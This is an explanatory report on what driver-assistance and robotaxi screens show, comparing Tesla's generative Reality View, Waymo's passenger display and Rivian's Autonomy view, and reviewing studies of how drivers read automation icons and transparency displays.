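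Early users have noticed some sluggishness. deCourville warns of possible lag, and Anderson found that the screen responded less well to taps and swipes than the older display. A slow response to a tap doesn't necessarily mean that the screen shows the street late, and neither article gives a measured delay.

A half-second delay in the visualization doesn't affect drivers who look through the windshield, but it does affect those who use the visualization in place of a direct view. Schock reports that some of the first drivers found the reversing camera almost superfluous. At parking speed, the car travels about half a meter during the delay, which could matter if a child walks behind it. The reversing camera also has the advantage of showing whatever is in front of its lens.

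### Does it show what the driving model recognizes?

The conclusion in TMTPost, that the driving model has recognized the obstacles on the screen, goes further than the design allows.

An accurate picture is at least good evidence that the shared encoder is working. The generator can draw on the current features, its last picture, random noise, and general knowledge of streets from its training. If it draws an oddly shaped puddle in exactly the right place, noise and general knowledge could hardly have produced that detail. The information must have come from the cameras through the encoder, now or a moment earlier, and the driving model received it too. The colored lights in a roadside tree that TMTPost mentions are the same sort of detail.

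The generated picture is much weaker evidence about the driving model, which can ignore features that don't help it drive. 新智元 quotes an owner who was amazed that FSD version 15 could recognize ocean waves. Waves on the screen show that the generator can draw the sea, but they give no reason to think that the driving model distinguishes waves from any other surface beyond the edge of the road. That mistake is harmless with waves, but a driver who reasons the same way about a cyclist may not brake because the cyclist looks so real on the screen. In 2019, Tesla's display was already drawing red lights that the cars didn't brake for.

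The picture may also contain things that were missing from the encoder's output. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) presents another company's real-time video model, which can turn a single image into an explorable three-dimensional scene. One photograph doesn't show the back of a building, so the model has to generate it based on what buildings generally look like. The model also produces convincing shadows and reflections, so a scene can have both and still be inaccurate.

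Tesla's generator has far more input than one photograph, but it also has to invent parts of the scene, because it shows a view from above the car, where there is no camera. The real cameras can't see the roof of a tall van or much of the road behind it. Both may be visible from the virtual viewpoint, so the generator has to fill them in. Schock, in an article written with the help of AI tools, likewise describes generative AI as filling gaps in the camera images.

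Suppose a cyclist is behind the van and none of the cameras has seen them. Bare road is the most plausible thing for the generator to draw. The older display would also have shown no cyclist, but it would have left the area gray in an obvious diagram. Reality View can show asphalt with the right texture and a shadow across it, and the driver can't tell that the generator made up this patch of road but copied the patch next to it from a camera. If the cameras saw the cyclist a few seconds ago, the features may still hold a trace, and the generator may draw the cyclist at a predicted position, where they would look just as solid as a cyclist the cameras can see.

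A generated picture can hide uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose the features fit a distant cyclist in 60 percent of cases and an empty road in 40 percent. A well-trained generator that started from fresh noise each time would draw a complete cyclist in about six tries out of ten and an empty road in the other four, so the picture would flicker much as a raw display does. But because the generator starts from its last picture, it will tend to keep whichever version it drew first. The driver would see a steady cyclist or a steady empty road, and couldn't tell from either how uncertain the detection was.

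Some faults remain visible. Anderson saw curbs and lane markings morph and shift. TMTPost reports that the lettering on road signs drifts and warps as the car approaches, with a slight shimmer typical of early AI video. These faults are harder to interpret than a flickering cyclist. Garbled lettering could mean that the encoder hasn't captured the text, or equally that a small generator running on half an accelerator can't draw fine print, while the driving model reads the sign without trouble. A generator trained on thousands of speed-limit signs might also draw a crisp number that isn't the one on the sign.

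The old and new displays therefore tend to fail differently. When a stock figure in the old display vanished or turned from a bicycle into a van, the driver could at least see which object the software was having trouble with. In Reality View, the visible faults that users have described affect surfaces, edges and text. If the generator leaves out a cyclist, it will probably draw a convincing road in the same place.

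Tesla could test the claim in two stages. To check whether the picture is accurate, it could film the car from a drone and count the road users that the generated view omits, misplaces or invents. To check whether the driving model uses what the picture shows, it could erase a cyclist from recorded drives and see whether the car's planned path changes along with the picture. No test of either kind appears in the press accounts of the release. deCourville nevertheless suggests that Reality View can help people understand how their car perceives the world.

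## What do other carmakers and robotaxi operators choose to show?

Most other companies still build their pictures from ready-made models, but their audiences differ. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, shows the street to passengers, who don't have to supervise the driving. The display from Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, is for drivers, who may have to brake at any moment.

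On Rivian's latest instrument cluster display, the driver can replace the picture of the road with a map, but the picture returns when the driver turns on hands-free driving. A passenger in Waymo's newest van, by contrast, can dim the screen until it shows only a little trip information.

### Waymo's passenger screen

Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, explained the design in an early 2019 interview, Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, and in a 2025 talk, Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*. His team started by watching passengers in cars with human drivers. A passenger looking at a phone feels the car slow down, glances up, sees the driver watching a jogger, and goes back to the phone. A driverless car has no driver to watch, so the screen has to provide that cue.

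The screen therefore shows the car's planned path in green as well as the road users around it. When the car waits for a pedestrian, the screen highlights the crosswalk and displays the reason over the scene, such as "yielding to pedestrians" (Waymo, 2019). This message lets passengers work out which of the detected people changed the car's plan, which they couldn't do from the figures alone. The car also plays a sound if it brakes suddenly for something passengers can't see.

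Waymo's engineers use a much denser display, which shows everything the car detects and what affects its behavior. They can use it to check, for example, whether and how new code changes the way the car treats a cyclist. Powell's team thought this display was far too complex for people who only want to get across town. The designer Alexander led the redesign of a robotaxi's passenger screen, also starting from an engineering view, which Alexander calls "non-soothing". The new version was meant to show everything the car saw, but in a "friendly reassuring way".

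At first, Waymo's designers drew nearby traffic from the points that the car's laser scanner measures. A laser reflects only off surfaces that face it, so the other cars looked half finished, and riders told Waymo that its car didn't seem to see very well. The engineers objected that it could see three football fields away when nothing blocked the view. The designers tried filling in the missing sides, but the result still looked "buggy", so they switched to plain solid shapes.

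Here, the raw display made the system look worse than it was. The gaps came from the way lasers work, and a supervising driver who took them for detection failures would have been mistaken. But a solid shape looks just as complete when the software has misjudged a vehicle's size or position.

Waymo kept the laser points for pedestrians and cyclists. Riders liked seeing arms and legs move, and the points make a person on crutches or in a wheelchair recognizable without a special model. According to Google Design, a blue line under a cyclist and a white one under a pedestrian show that the software can tell them apart. The passenger sees both the measurement and the software's interpretation of it, so the display is closer to an engineer's overlay than one with stock figures. It probably still wouldn't reveal a pedestrian the software missed, because Waymo removes most other laser points from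 the scene, and any left from that pedestrian wouldn't be marked as a person.

Powell thinks that drawing traffic cones, a small addition, was more worthwhile than almost anything else. Early riders were nervous around roadworks, which could appear within hours, because they doubted that the car understood the new layout. The software already recognized cones, so the designers only had to start drawing them. Riders still tell Waymo's researchers they are impressed that the car understands the pattern the cones make. Their earlier doubts are consistent with Colley and colleagues' view that people assume the car hasn't detected objects that the display doesn't show. But Powell gave no figures in the talk for how much drawing the cones changed riders' trust.

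Riders also asked why the screen had no buildings. Waymo added them from Google Maps, so a building on the screen doesn't show that the sensors detected it. The designers dimmed the buildings so they wouldn't distract from cars and people, and chose muted colors after finding brighter ones intrusive. Powell says the screen shouldn't feel like a video game, which is what early viewers compared Tesla's Reality View to.

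### Waymo's 2026 redesign

In 2019 Waymo said it showed the simplified view of the street "at all times". That view is less prominent in its newer van, the Ojai. The van has three passenger screens, and what each one shows depends on where people sit, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). A passenger alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other screens may show only trip status or a media player. Calm Mode dims the passenger's screen and leaves "very minimal trip info".

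Waymo calls this its first major interface redesign in years. Li, in *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls*, notes that the buttons are much larger than in the older Jaguar cars and that ride information stays in view while passengers use the music and cabin controls. The announcement doesn't mention the street scene, which the main screen may well still show. The stated purpose of the redesign is relaxation, rather than any finding that riders no longer need the picture. The van is also no longer limited to a small trial. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reported in August that anyone could ride in one in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

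The Ojai also has a voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini, that answers questions about the trip and about Waymo. It has no access to real-time driving data, so passengers who want to know why the car has just stopped still have to look at the screen or out the window.

### Rivian's Autonomy view

Rivian's Autonomy view shows the surrounding lanes and vehicles, according to release notes reproduced on the owners' site Rivian Roamer. It accompanies Universal Hands-Free, a partial automation system that checks that the driver is looking at the road and works on more than 3.5 million miles of road with marked lanes in the United States and Canada. An update that began in December 2025 let drivers replace the view with a map, but the view returns when they engage hands-free driving or when the parking sensors react to something.

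The same update zoomed the picture out to show more of the road behind, giving drivers context for lane changes and turns. According to the launch notes in RivianTrackr's *2026.20*, the view in Rivian's newer and cheaper R2 also zooms out during a lane change so that the driver can "observe the system in action". Unlike most of Waymo's reasons, these are about informing a driver who supervises the system. But looking at the display still conflicts with watching the mirrors and the road alongside, which the driver most needs to do during a lane change.

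Rivian has steadily added to what its display shows. RivianTrackr's *Rivian Software Update 2026.03* (2026) describes an early 2026 update that moved the display to a newer version of the Unreal Engine, which could draw more of the surrounding vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. Before then, the graphics had apparently limited the number of figures, so a cyclist on a crowded street could have been missing from the screen because the engine had too much to draw. Lambert (2026) explains in *Rivian rolls out RivianOS 2, unifying software across R1 and R2* that first-generation trucks still use the older engine, which keeps their screens responsive on older computers. Two Rivians on the same street may therefore draw different numbers of road users even if they detect them equally well.

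In August 2026 the R2 began to show traffic lights, stop signs and traffic cones. Rivian says in the release notes, which Rivian Roamer (2026) reproduces, that this gives drivers "a more complete visualization of traffic conditions". But Rivian warns on its website that Universal Hands-Free will not stop or slow down for lights or stop signs. *Rivian Universal Hands-Free at One Year, Point to Point Next* (Castillo, 2026) reports that this was still true on November 30. In 2019, Tesla's display also showed lights and stop signs that its driver assistance did not stop for.

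Rivian also notifies drivers as they approach lights and stop signs, and the early 2026 update made these notifications appear sooner. They are clearer than the drawing, since a drawn stop sign looks the same whether or not the car will stop.

The display shows little about where the car is going, because Universal Hands-Free keeps to its lane, makes no turns and doesn't follow the navigation route. It will have more to show with Point to Point, which follows the route through turns and city streets and so gives drivers many more planned maneuvers to check. Owners in an early-access program in California and Florida are due to get it in December 2026.

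### The same cone on two screens

Cones on Waymo's screen reassure passengers that the car can handle the roadworks ahead. The R2's screen also shows cones, but Rivian warned in its January 2026 notes that Universal Hands-Free won't steer in response to temporary lanes marked by them. In November, Castillo still listed closed and shifting lanes among the things the system couldn't handle. A driver who interprets the cones as Waymo's riders did will wrongly expect the R2 to follow them.

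| On the screen | In a Waymo robotaxi | In a Rivian R2 using Universal Hands-Free |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cones | The car finds its way through the roadworks | The driver must steer if the cones mark a temporary lane |
| A red light | The car stops | The driver must brake |
| A person on a crosswalk | A highlight means that the car is yielding | The driver must judge whether the car will slow down |
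| No figure where a cyclist is riding | The passenger has nothing to do | The driver may have to brake or steer |

Rivian's notes say that Universal Hands-Free won't detect bike lanes, and won't "detect and react to" open doors, debris or trailers. An R2 might correctly draw a cyclist riding close to parked cars, but not show the opening door that is about to push the cyclist into the R2's lane. The driver has to see the door through the windshield, and may have read the warning about doors only once, months earlier, in a long list.

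The software is sometimes wrong about ordinary traffic too. *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers 24,214 Rivians whose hands-free highway software might "incorrectly identify other vehicles". Rivian had fixed all but 64 of them by the end of July 2026. It isn't clear from the report whether the same mistakes appeared on drivers' screens.

A Waymo passenger who saw such a mistake could do little except ask the car to pull over. A display that makes the car's perception look better than it is might delay that request, so reassuring passengers carries a small risk even in a robotaxi. In Jalopnik's *How Waymo Plans To Ease Your Autonomous Car Anxiety*, Saswat Panigrahi, a director of product at Waymo, says a rider falling asleep is the ultimate compliment, whereas Rivian monitors its drivers' attention to keep them from falling asleep.

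### Why supervised cars have a passenger's picture

Despite this difference, the two kinds of car have similar displays. In *EMMI*, Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022) observed that most systems then in use showed the surroundings, the car's trajectory and the obstacles it had detected. They cited both Waymo's passenger screen and Tesla's system as examples. They wrote that such displays are based on the idea that people who understand the car will trust and accept it.

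Their project was about highly automated cars, which people may not use at all if they trust them too little. They worried that too much information, or wrong information, would confuse people and reduce their trust in the car. Makers of supervised cars also have to worry about drivers trusting the car too much.

Brand image is another reason. On a page published by the engine's developer (Unreal Engine, 2024), Rivian's chief software officer, Wassym Bensaid, calls the company's new interface "playful" and says it helps owners feel that the software is made for them. The screen shows each owner's vehicle with its actual paint and wheels, and the drive-mode menus place it in a landscape with moving clouds and grass. The same engine draws the Autonomy view, but Rivian's executives were talking about the interface as a whole, so their remarks don't explain particular choices in that view.

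Chinese carmakers also present the display partly as an attraction. Gasgoo's *In the second half of the intelligent EV race* describes electric carmaker Xpeng's new interface, which includes a three-dimensional navigation view that shows individual lanes. Gasgoo treats this view as part of "service and interaction", which is separate from the AI model that drives the car. The same category includes an assistant that can explain landmarks, adjust the cabin lighting and start a massage.

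According to TMTPost, carmakers have competed on how detailed the models on the display are, how smoothly the picture moves and how many types of object the system recognizes. Buyers can judge all of these on a test drive. A wider range of objects could make a missing one easier for a supervising driver to interpret, because it is less likely to be missing just because the display doesn't show that type. Finer models and smoother motion only make the same detections look more convincing.

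## Do drivers understand lane lines and status symbols?

Carmakers showed lane lines, a steering-wheel icon and the vehicle ahead years before they added traffic cones and cyclists. A supervising driver needs these symbols more than most of the later additions, because they show whether the car or the driver is steering and whether the car is responding to the traffic ahead. Researchers have tested these symbols by showing people a display and asking what it means.

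### What each symbol stands for

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which steers the car. Each function has its own symbols, which vary from car to car. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control*, collected 23 displays for partial automation from 20 car brands. Some displays marked the gap to the vehicle ahead with separate blocks, others used a continuous carpet, and others drew only the vehicle. They usually showed an active function in green, blue, white or a mix of green and white. International standards cover the small icons for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, but no guideline covers the larger drawing in the middle of the instrument cluster. Perrier, Louw and colleagues (2019) noted that carmakers sometimes departed from the standard cruise-control icon,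 and that lane centering had no standard icon at the time.

| Symbol | What it usually means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | The cameras see the lane markings. In many cars, a color also means that the steering function is on | Whether the car can follow the lane around the next bend |
| Steering-wheel icon | In color, the car is steering. In gray, it is not | Why the car isn't steering, and whether the driver must hold the wheel |
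| Vehicle ahead | The sensors have detected a vehicle. If adaptive cruise control is on, the car keeps its distance from it | Whether the car will brake hard enough if that vehicle stops |

Lane lines are the easiest to misread because they can indicate both detection and control. Suppose a driver on a highway has both functions on, and the cluster shows a green line on each side of the car. The driver then brushes the brake pedal, which switches both functions off. In this hypothetical design, the lines turn white but stay on the screen because the cameras still detect the markings. A driver who takes the lines to mean "lane detected" will check the steering-wheel icon to find out who is steering, but one who takes them to mean "the car is keeping to this lane" will see nothing wrong. At 100 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane moves sideways by about half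 a meter per second, so with 90 centimeters to spare on each side, it crosses the line in less than two seconds.

The display can mislead the driver when the vehicle ahead disappears from it. IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019), an issue of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's newsletter, gives the example of a vehicle that goes over a hill and out of the radar's view. The display then shows an empty lane, and adaptive cruise control may speed up to the driver's set speed. But the driver saw the vehicle a moment ago and should be getting ready to brake.

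### The E-Class experiment

The institute, which US auto insurers fund, ran the most detailed test of these symbols in a production car. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's position in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class for *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*. Half saw a simple instrument cluster layout and half a complex one. Half of all participants also received a brief orientation to the icons beforehand. After each video, the researchers asked what adaptive cruise control and lane centering were doing and, if either was inactive, why.

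The E-Class had a car icon that was green when the system detected a vehicle ahead and gray when it didn't. Its steering-wheel icon, one of Carsten and Martens' examples, turned from green to gray when road conditions made lane centering inactive, sometimes after a brief yellow flash. The same color change therefore called for different responses. The driver had to steer when the wheel icon turned gray, but cruise control still worked when the car icon did, and the driver only had to brake if there really was something ahead.

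IIHS describes the results in words rather than percentages.

| State of the system | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control has changed the speed or detected a vehicle | Almost everyone understood | Almost everyone understood |
| Cruise control has not yet detected the vehicle ahead | Most people struggled | Most people struggled |
| Lane centering is temporarily inactive | Most people struggled | Many recognized it |
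| The reason lane centering is inactive | Fewer understood it than with training | People often couldn't explain it |

The undetected vehicle matters most for the dispute over visible errors. These participants were well placed to compare the screen with the road, since they had no car to control and the researchers asked them directly about the system. Most still didn't understand what was happening. *Driving Automation Research Program* (Teoh, 2019), a talk on the institute's work, has this result under the heading "ACC limitations were poorly recognized" (ACC is adaptive cruise control). The vehicle in the video was beyond the sensors' range, so this wasn't a fault. But a driver would see the same gray icon if the sensors had missed a vehicle close ahead.

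Training may have helped with the gray wheel but not the gray car because the two require different knowledge. Drivers can answer the question about lane centering once they learn that a gray wheel means "not steering." To answer the question about the gray car, they need to know both that it means "no vehicle detected" and that the sensors' limited range can keep the system from detecting a vehicle in plain view. Mueller and colleagues also found that people recognized the system's state more accurately when they used valid sources of information, and that training affected which sources they used. Some of the mistakes therefore probably came from looking at the wrong symbol.

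The cluster's layout made no difference to how well people recognized what cruise control was doing, and the complex layout didn't make lane centering easier to follow. But each combination of the two layouts and two training levels had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

*Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* also reports that people understood lasting states better than changes that might require them to act. Those changes tend to come when a driver has good reason to be looking at the road instead of a small icon. For example, in the institute's road tests, which Teoh summarizes, lane centering often had trouble with curves and hills.

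The videos differ from real driving in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The participants expected questions, so they probably studied the cluster more closely than a driver would, but they couldn't feel the car drift or speed up.

### Does the style of drawing matter?

Kim and colleagues tested whether better drawings could clear up the confusion. Their online survey, run in April and May 2023, included 1,080 people from the UK, the US and Germany who had used partial automation. Each person saw one of 45 still pictures of an instrument cluster. The pictures combined three ways of drawing the vehicle ahead, five ways of showing the steering function and three ways of saying whether the driver had to hold the wheel. The steering function appeared as a highlighted lane, a lane with the adjacent lanes, a steering wheel, or a lane and a wheel together.

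The different versions of the lanes and lead vehicles had no measurable effect on who people thought was in control. Over 200 people saw each version of the steering display, so a large effect would probably have shown up. Every picture showed the steering function as active, but more than 18 percent of people thought the driver was doing all the steering. About 16 percent thought the car was doing all of it, which is the more dangerous mistake.

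The answers may have varied partly because the cars themselves differ. Kim and colleagues note that most lane-keeping systems help only when needed and expect the driver to keep steering, while Tesla's Autopilot doesn't require active steering. A green lane looks much the same in both, so respondents may have answered from experience with their own cars.

The survey doesn't show that the drawings are useless, because every picture also contained the same two small icons for speed and steering, and respondents could have relied on those. The pictures were still and always showed both functions on, so the survey compared ways of drawing an active system. It didn't test whether people notice a lane line disappearing or changing color.

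No single element affected trust either, but trust fell for one combination. It used a steering wheel icon to show that the steering function was active and a second wheel icon, with hands on it, to instruct the driver to hold the wheel. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar icons with different meanings may have caused the drop, but this was one low score among many combinations and the finding needs to be replicated.

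### Mode confusion on the road

Drivers can notice a change in the automation from how the car moves, without reading any symbol. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes a 2020 road study by Wilson and others in which drivers often discovered that the automation was off when the car didn't slow down as they expected. The car's speed is a poor substitute for a clear display, because by then the car is already closer to whatever it should have slowed down for.

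Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson ran a road trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, in September 2022. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a city highway at up to 80 km/h for about 45 minutes. They could use partial automation with their hands on the wheel, and on some stretches they could switch to what seemed to be Level 3 automation and let go. A hidden driver in the back seat was actually driving. Each participant used one cluster design on the way out and another on the way back.

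Three participants accidentally switched off partial automation six times in total by pressing a pedal. They eventually noticed from the instrument cluster, for example when it stopped showing a detected lane, but they didn't understand the cause. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." A missing lane would lead most people to suspect the road markings rather than the pedal, which may be why the same people kept making the mistake.

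Despite the researchers' instructions, five participants let go of the wheel in partial automation, or held their hands just off it, a total of 11 times. Some may have been testing the car, and others may have thought they were in Level 3. Four cases occurred with a design that had a large picture of a hand on the wheel, and seven with a design that had a small icon. The researchers take this as a sign that the interface can reduce confusion, but the evidence is thin because all 11 cases came from five people. In the same trial, participants using one design tried 16 times to start Level 3 where it wasn't available, compared with 3 times with the other design. The researchers did not attribute this much larger difference to the designs, which both gave the same kind of information about availability.

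Three participants were unsure who was driving after the car first asked them to take over from Level 3. Two had expected the car to return to partial automation, which they had been using before, but it switched to manual driving. A driver with that expectation might wait for the car to steer.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, apparently analyze the same drives. They conclude that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause of the errors, which occurred with both designs. Having several modes in one car also seems to cause errors. In a 2018 study by Feldhütter and others, which Kim and colleagues summarize, drivers who alternated between partial automation and Level 3 made more mode errors than those who had only partial automation.

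Drivers can also read every icon correctly and still misunderstand their role. In interviews that Novakazi and others published in 2021, some people who had used partial automation thought it performed so well that they were no longer responsible for driving. The display correctly showed that the car was steering, and better icons wouldn't have changed what these drivers concluded from that.

Similar problems appeared in a production car. In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analyzed videos of people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on public roads and found mode errors, complacency and over-trust. Some drivers failed to switch Autopilot on properly, and others didn't realize it was off. Like Endsley's diary, the study describes a much older version of the car.

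A more recent survey found that many owners don't know which functions their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners and lessees in the summer of 2025. All of their cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, according to an equipment catalogue. Yet 17.1 percent said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent said it had no lane keeping. Mistakes were more common with older cars. The researchers' model estimated that about 61 percent of answers about lane keeping were correct for 2021 cars, compared with over 90 percent for 2025 cars.

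An owner who thinks the car has no lane keeping has little reason to learn what a green steering wheel symbol means. The opposite mistake, relying on a function the car lacks, would be more dangerous, but the survey couldn't detect it because every car in the sample had both functions.

### Which remedies work?

Some of the best evidence is for plain words. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 82.5 percent of people shown a picture with no message about holding the wheel knew that they had to hold it. An icon of hands on a wheel raised this to 87.8 percent, and adding the text "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to about 94 percent. All of them had read a few minutes earlier that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, so the gap could be wider among drivers without that recent reminder. The text also led more people to think that the driver was doing all the steering, which was wrong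 but safer than the opposite belief.

The survey measured only what people knew, and in Gothenburg some drivers let go of the wheel after instructions to hold it. Text might help more if it explained a change as it happened. A message such as "Steering off: brake pressed" would have answered the question that puzzled the Gothenburg drivers. Kim and colleagues recommend messages that explain why a system switched off, but they didn't test any.

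Steering and speed control need separate icons because one can keep working when the other stops. In the Gothenburg car, speed control kept working when the cameras lost the lane markings, so a single "automation on" symbol would have been misleading whether it stayed lit or went out. But the E-Class and every picture in the online survey had separate icons, and people were still confused. Neither study compared separate icons with a combined one, so we don't know how much they help.

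The icons also have to look different from one another and have only one meaning each. Carmakers use a steering wheel symbol both to show that the car is steering and to tell the driver to hold the wheel. Only some versions include hands, and a driver may reasonably take a wheel without them to mean that hands are unnecessary. Perrier, Louw and Carsten (2021) tested such icons with users in *User‑centred design evaluation of symbols for adaptive cruise control (ACC)*. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues report that drivers in that study found the lane-keeping icons ambiguous.

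A second cue helps only if it adds something to the first. The text in the survey worked because it explained the icon beside it. The E-Class could show a lead vehicle as a small icon and as a larger drawing in the center of the cluster, but both meant the same thing, so a driver who didn't know why the icon was gray would learn nothing more from the empty space in the drawing.

Drivers can notice a sound without looking at the instrument cluster. Carsten and Martens worried about silent changes for this reason, and *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review on a UK government website, recommends feedback through more than one sense. But drivers in the 2020 study by Wilson and others failed to notice that they had accidentally switched the automation off, even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. This doesn't show that sounds make no difference,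 which would require comparing the same change with and without a sound. IIHS adds that drivers often find audible alerts annoying. A carmaker might therefore reserve a distinctive sound for when the driver has to start steering, and leave it out when cruise control stops detecting a distant car.

In the E-Class experiment, brief training clearly helped people recognize that lane centering was inactive, but it didn't help them recognize that the car hadn't detected a vehicle. The researchers tested people straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would remember months later. The 2025 owner survey compared people who were rightly confident that their car had a function with people who were wrongly confident that it didn't. The first group was more likely to mention having used the function, having had a dealer explain it or getting clear feedback from the car.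 That fits the idea that instruction helps, but people who already knew about a function were also more likely to use it and ask about it.

Designers can also make the changes themselves easier to predict. Kim and colleagues recommend that a car always follow the same rule when it hands back control, whatever mode the driver was using before. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, drivers preferred to go straight from Level 3 to manual driving, which is what the Gothenburg car did. Two of its drivers expected something else, so a car that follows this rule still needs to announce the change when it happens.

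Another safeguard is to monitor drivers for signs of disengagement, which Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) recommend for partial automation in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*. A monitoring system can prompt drivers who have stopped paying attention, whether or not they understand the icons. It is less likely to help a driver who is watching the road with both hands resting on the wheel but wrongly believes that the car is steering.

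## How much of the system's reasoning should the screen show?

A message explaining why the automation had switched off would have helped some of the Gothenburg drivers. A screen could also explain what the car does in traffic and show what the system expects other road users to do. But each addition takes time to read, and a supervising driver has little time to spare.

### Three levels of transparency

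Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for deciding what to show. They worked mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory and designed the model for people who supervise robots and planning software, which they call agents. It lists what an agent's interface should show for each of the three parts of Endsley's situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers why, including the constraints the agent takes into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain its predictions are. These levels are unrelated to the SAE levels of driving automation.

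Suppose a woman is standing at the curb beside a crosswalk and the car has begun to slow. The screen could show any of the following.

| On the screen | Level in the transparency model | Stage of the driving software |
|---|---|---|
| A figure at the curb | 1: what the system perceives | Perception |
| A planned path that ends before the crosswalk | 1: what the car is about to do | Planning |
| The label "Slowing for pedestrian" | 2: why the car is slowing | No stage of its own |
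| An arrow from the woman across the road | 3: what the system expects her to do | Prediction |
| A yellow circle above her, meaning that she may or may not cross | 3: how sure the system is | Prediction |

The model's levels are based on the questions a person might ask, so they don't match the software's stages, which follow the order in which it processes data. The software works out the planned path last, but the path belongs to the first level because it shows what the car is about to do. Uncertainty can arise at any stage, but the model puts all of it in the third level, so a faint outline around a doubtful detection would belong there.

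Reasons for the car's actions are harder to show because no stage of the system outputs them. In a conventional system, engineers can generate a label by checking which object made the planner brake. In an end-to-end system, the label would have to come from a separate output, as the on-screen picture does, and it could give the wrong reason even when the car brakes correctly.

A display doesn't need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The driver approaching the crosswalk may need to see only that the car plans to stop, and where. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the model and describes the levels as independent. It also makes the exchange two-way, so that a person can correct the agent, for example by telling it to ignore a constraint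 that doesn't matter, but most car displays offer little of this two-way exchange.

Chen and colleagues did not expect people to trust an agent more just because its interface was more transparent, since knowing more about an unreliable agent should lower their trust in it. They also expected that reading the extra information would add work.

### Tests with robots

The 2018 paper reviews several experiments based on the model. In one, participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included the robot's predictions as well as its actions and reasons. Also showing the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

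In another experiment, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation. A second added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. Participants were less complacent and chose better routes when the agent added only the reason. When it also gave the age, they did about as badly as when it gave no reason.

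The age of a fog report matters because the fog may have lifted, but participants had to work out what the age implied while doing several other tasks. The researchers think this ambiguity may explain the result. Participants also reported more trust with the two versions that led to worse decisions, so choosing a display by its trust ratings would have ruled out the best one.

In a follow-up, participants had information about both the original route and the alternative. This time the reasons seemed to hurt people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency to complacency, while others coped better.

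In two experiments on choosing plans for groups of unmanned vehicles, participants were best at accepting an agent's good plans and rejecting its bad ones with the fullest display, which showed the agent's actions, reasons and predictions, including its uncertainty. In the second experiment, however, they also took longer to decide with this display. A delay of a few seconds is often acceptable when someone is comparing plans, but not when a driver is approaching a crosswalk.

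### Eight versions of one city drive

The most systematic comparison for cars is a 2022 study by Colley and colleagues, who mocked up a windshield display that could show the results of perception, prediction and planning separately. They filmed a drive through the busy center of Ulm, Germany, from the passenger seat and made eight versions of the video, one for each combination of the three kinds of graphics, including none. Each of 216 people in the United States watched one version online, about 27 per version. Nearly three-quarters were women, and the average age was 26.

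Neural networks produced the colored markings on detected objects and the guesses about which pedestrians would cross, so these graphics contained real errors and flicker. The researchers drew the vehicles' paths by hand. They asked viewers to imagine riding in the car and rate the experience.

The predictions did worst.

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1–20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
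| Too many graphics (1–7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| The car recognizes all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognizes all vehicles (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of the steering (1–7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |

The car steered identically in every version, but people who saw the predictions rated its steering lower. They were also more inclined to think they would have driven better themselves.

The markings on detected objects caused fewer problems and seemed most useful alongside the planned path. Viewers found the reasons for the car's behavior less clear when the path appeared without them than when there was no path, but clearer when both appeared. That makes sense, since a path that slows or bends is easier to understand if the display also marks what the car is responding to. But the researchers ran dozens of statistical tests, and this result was not among the strongest, so it may be due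 to chance. The effects of predictions on clutter and on ratings of pedestrian recognition were much stronger.

Almost no version did significantly better than the plain video on any measure. The eight groups didn't differ in their overall ratings of their own situation awareness, and trust was lower with the planned path than without it.

Viewers who had seen no predictions were more likely to want that kind of information, even though viewers who had seen predictions were unimpressed by them. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask drivers what they would like to see.

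### Why did the predictions do so badly?

Colley and colleagues suggest that the circles made viewers check the software's judgment against their own. People usually sense whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road without thinking about it. With a colored circle on the screen, they compare that sense with the software's prediction, which takes effort and draws attention to any disagreement. Some of the predictions were also wrong. Once viewers noticed the errors, their low opinion of the predictions may have spread to the car's other abilities, which psychologists call a halo effect. This could explain the lower ratings for steering.

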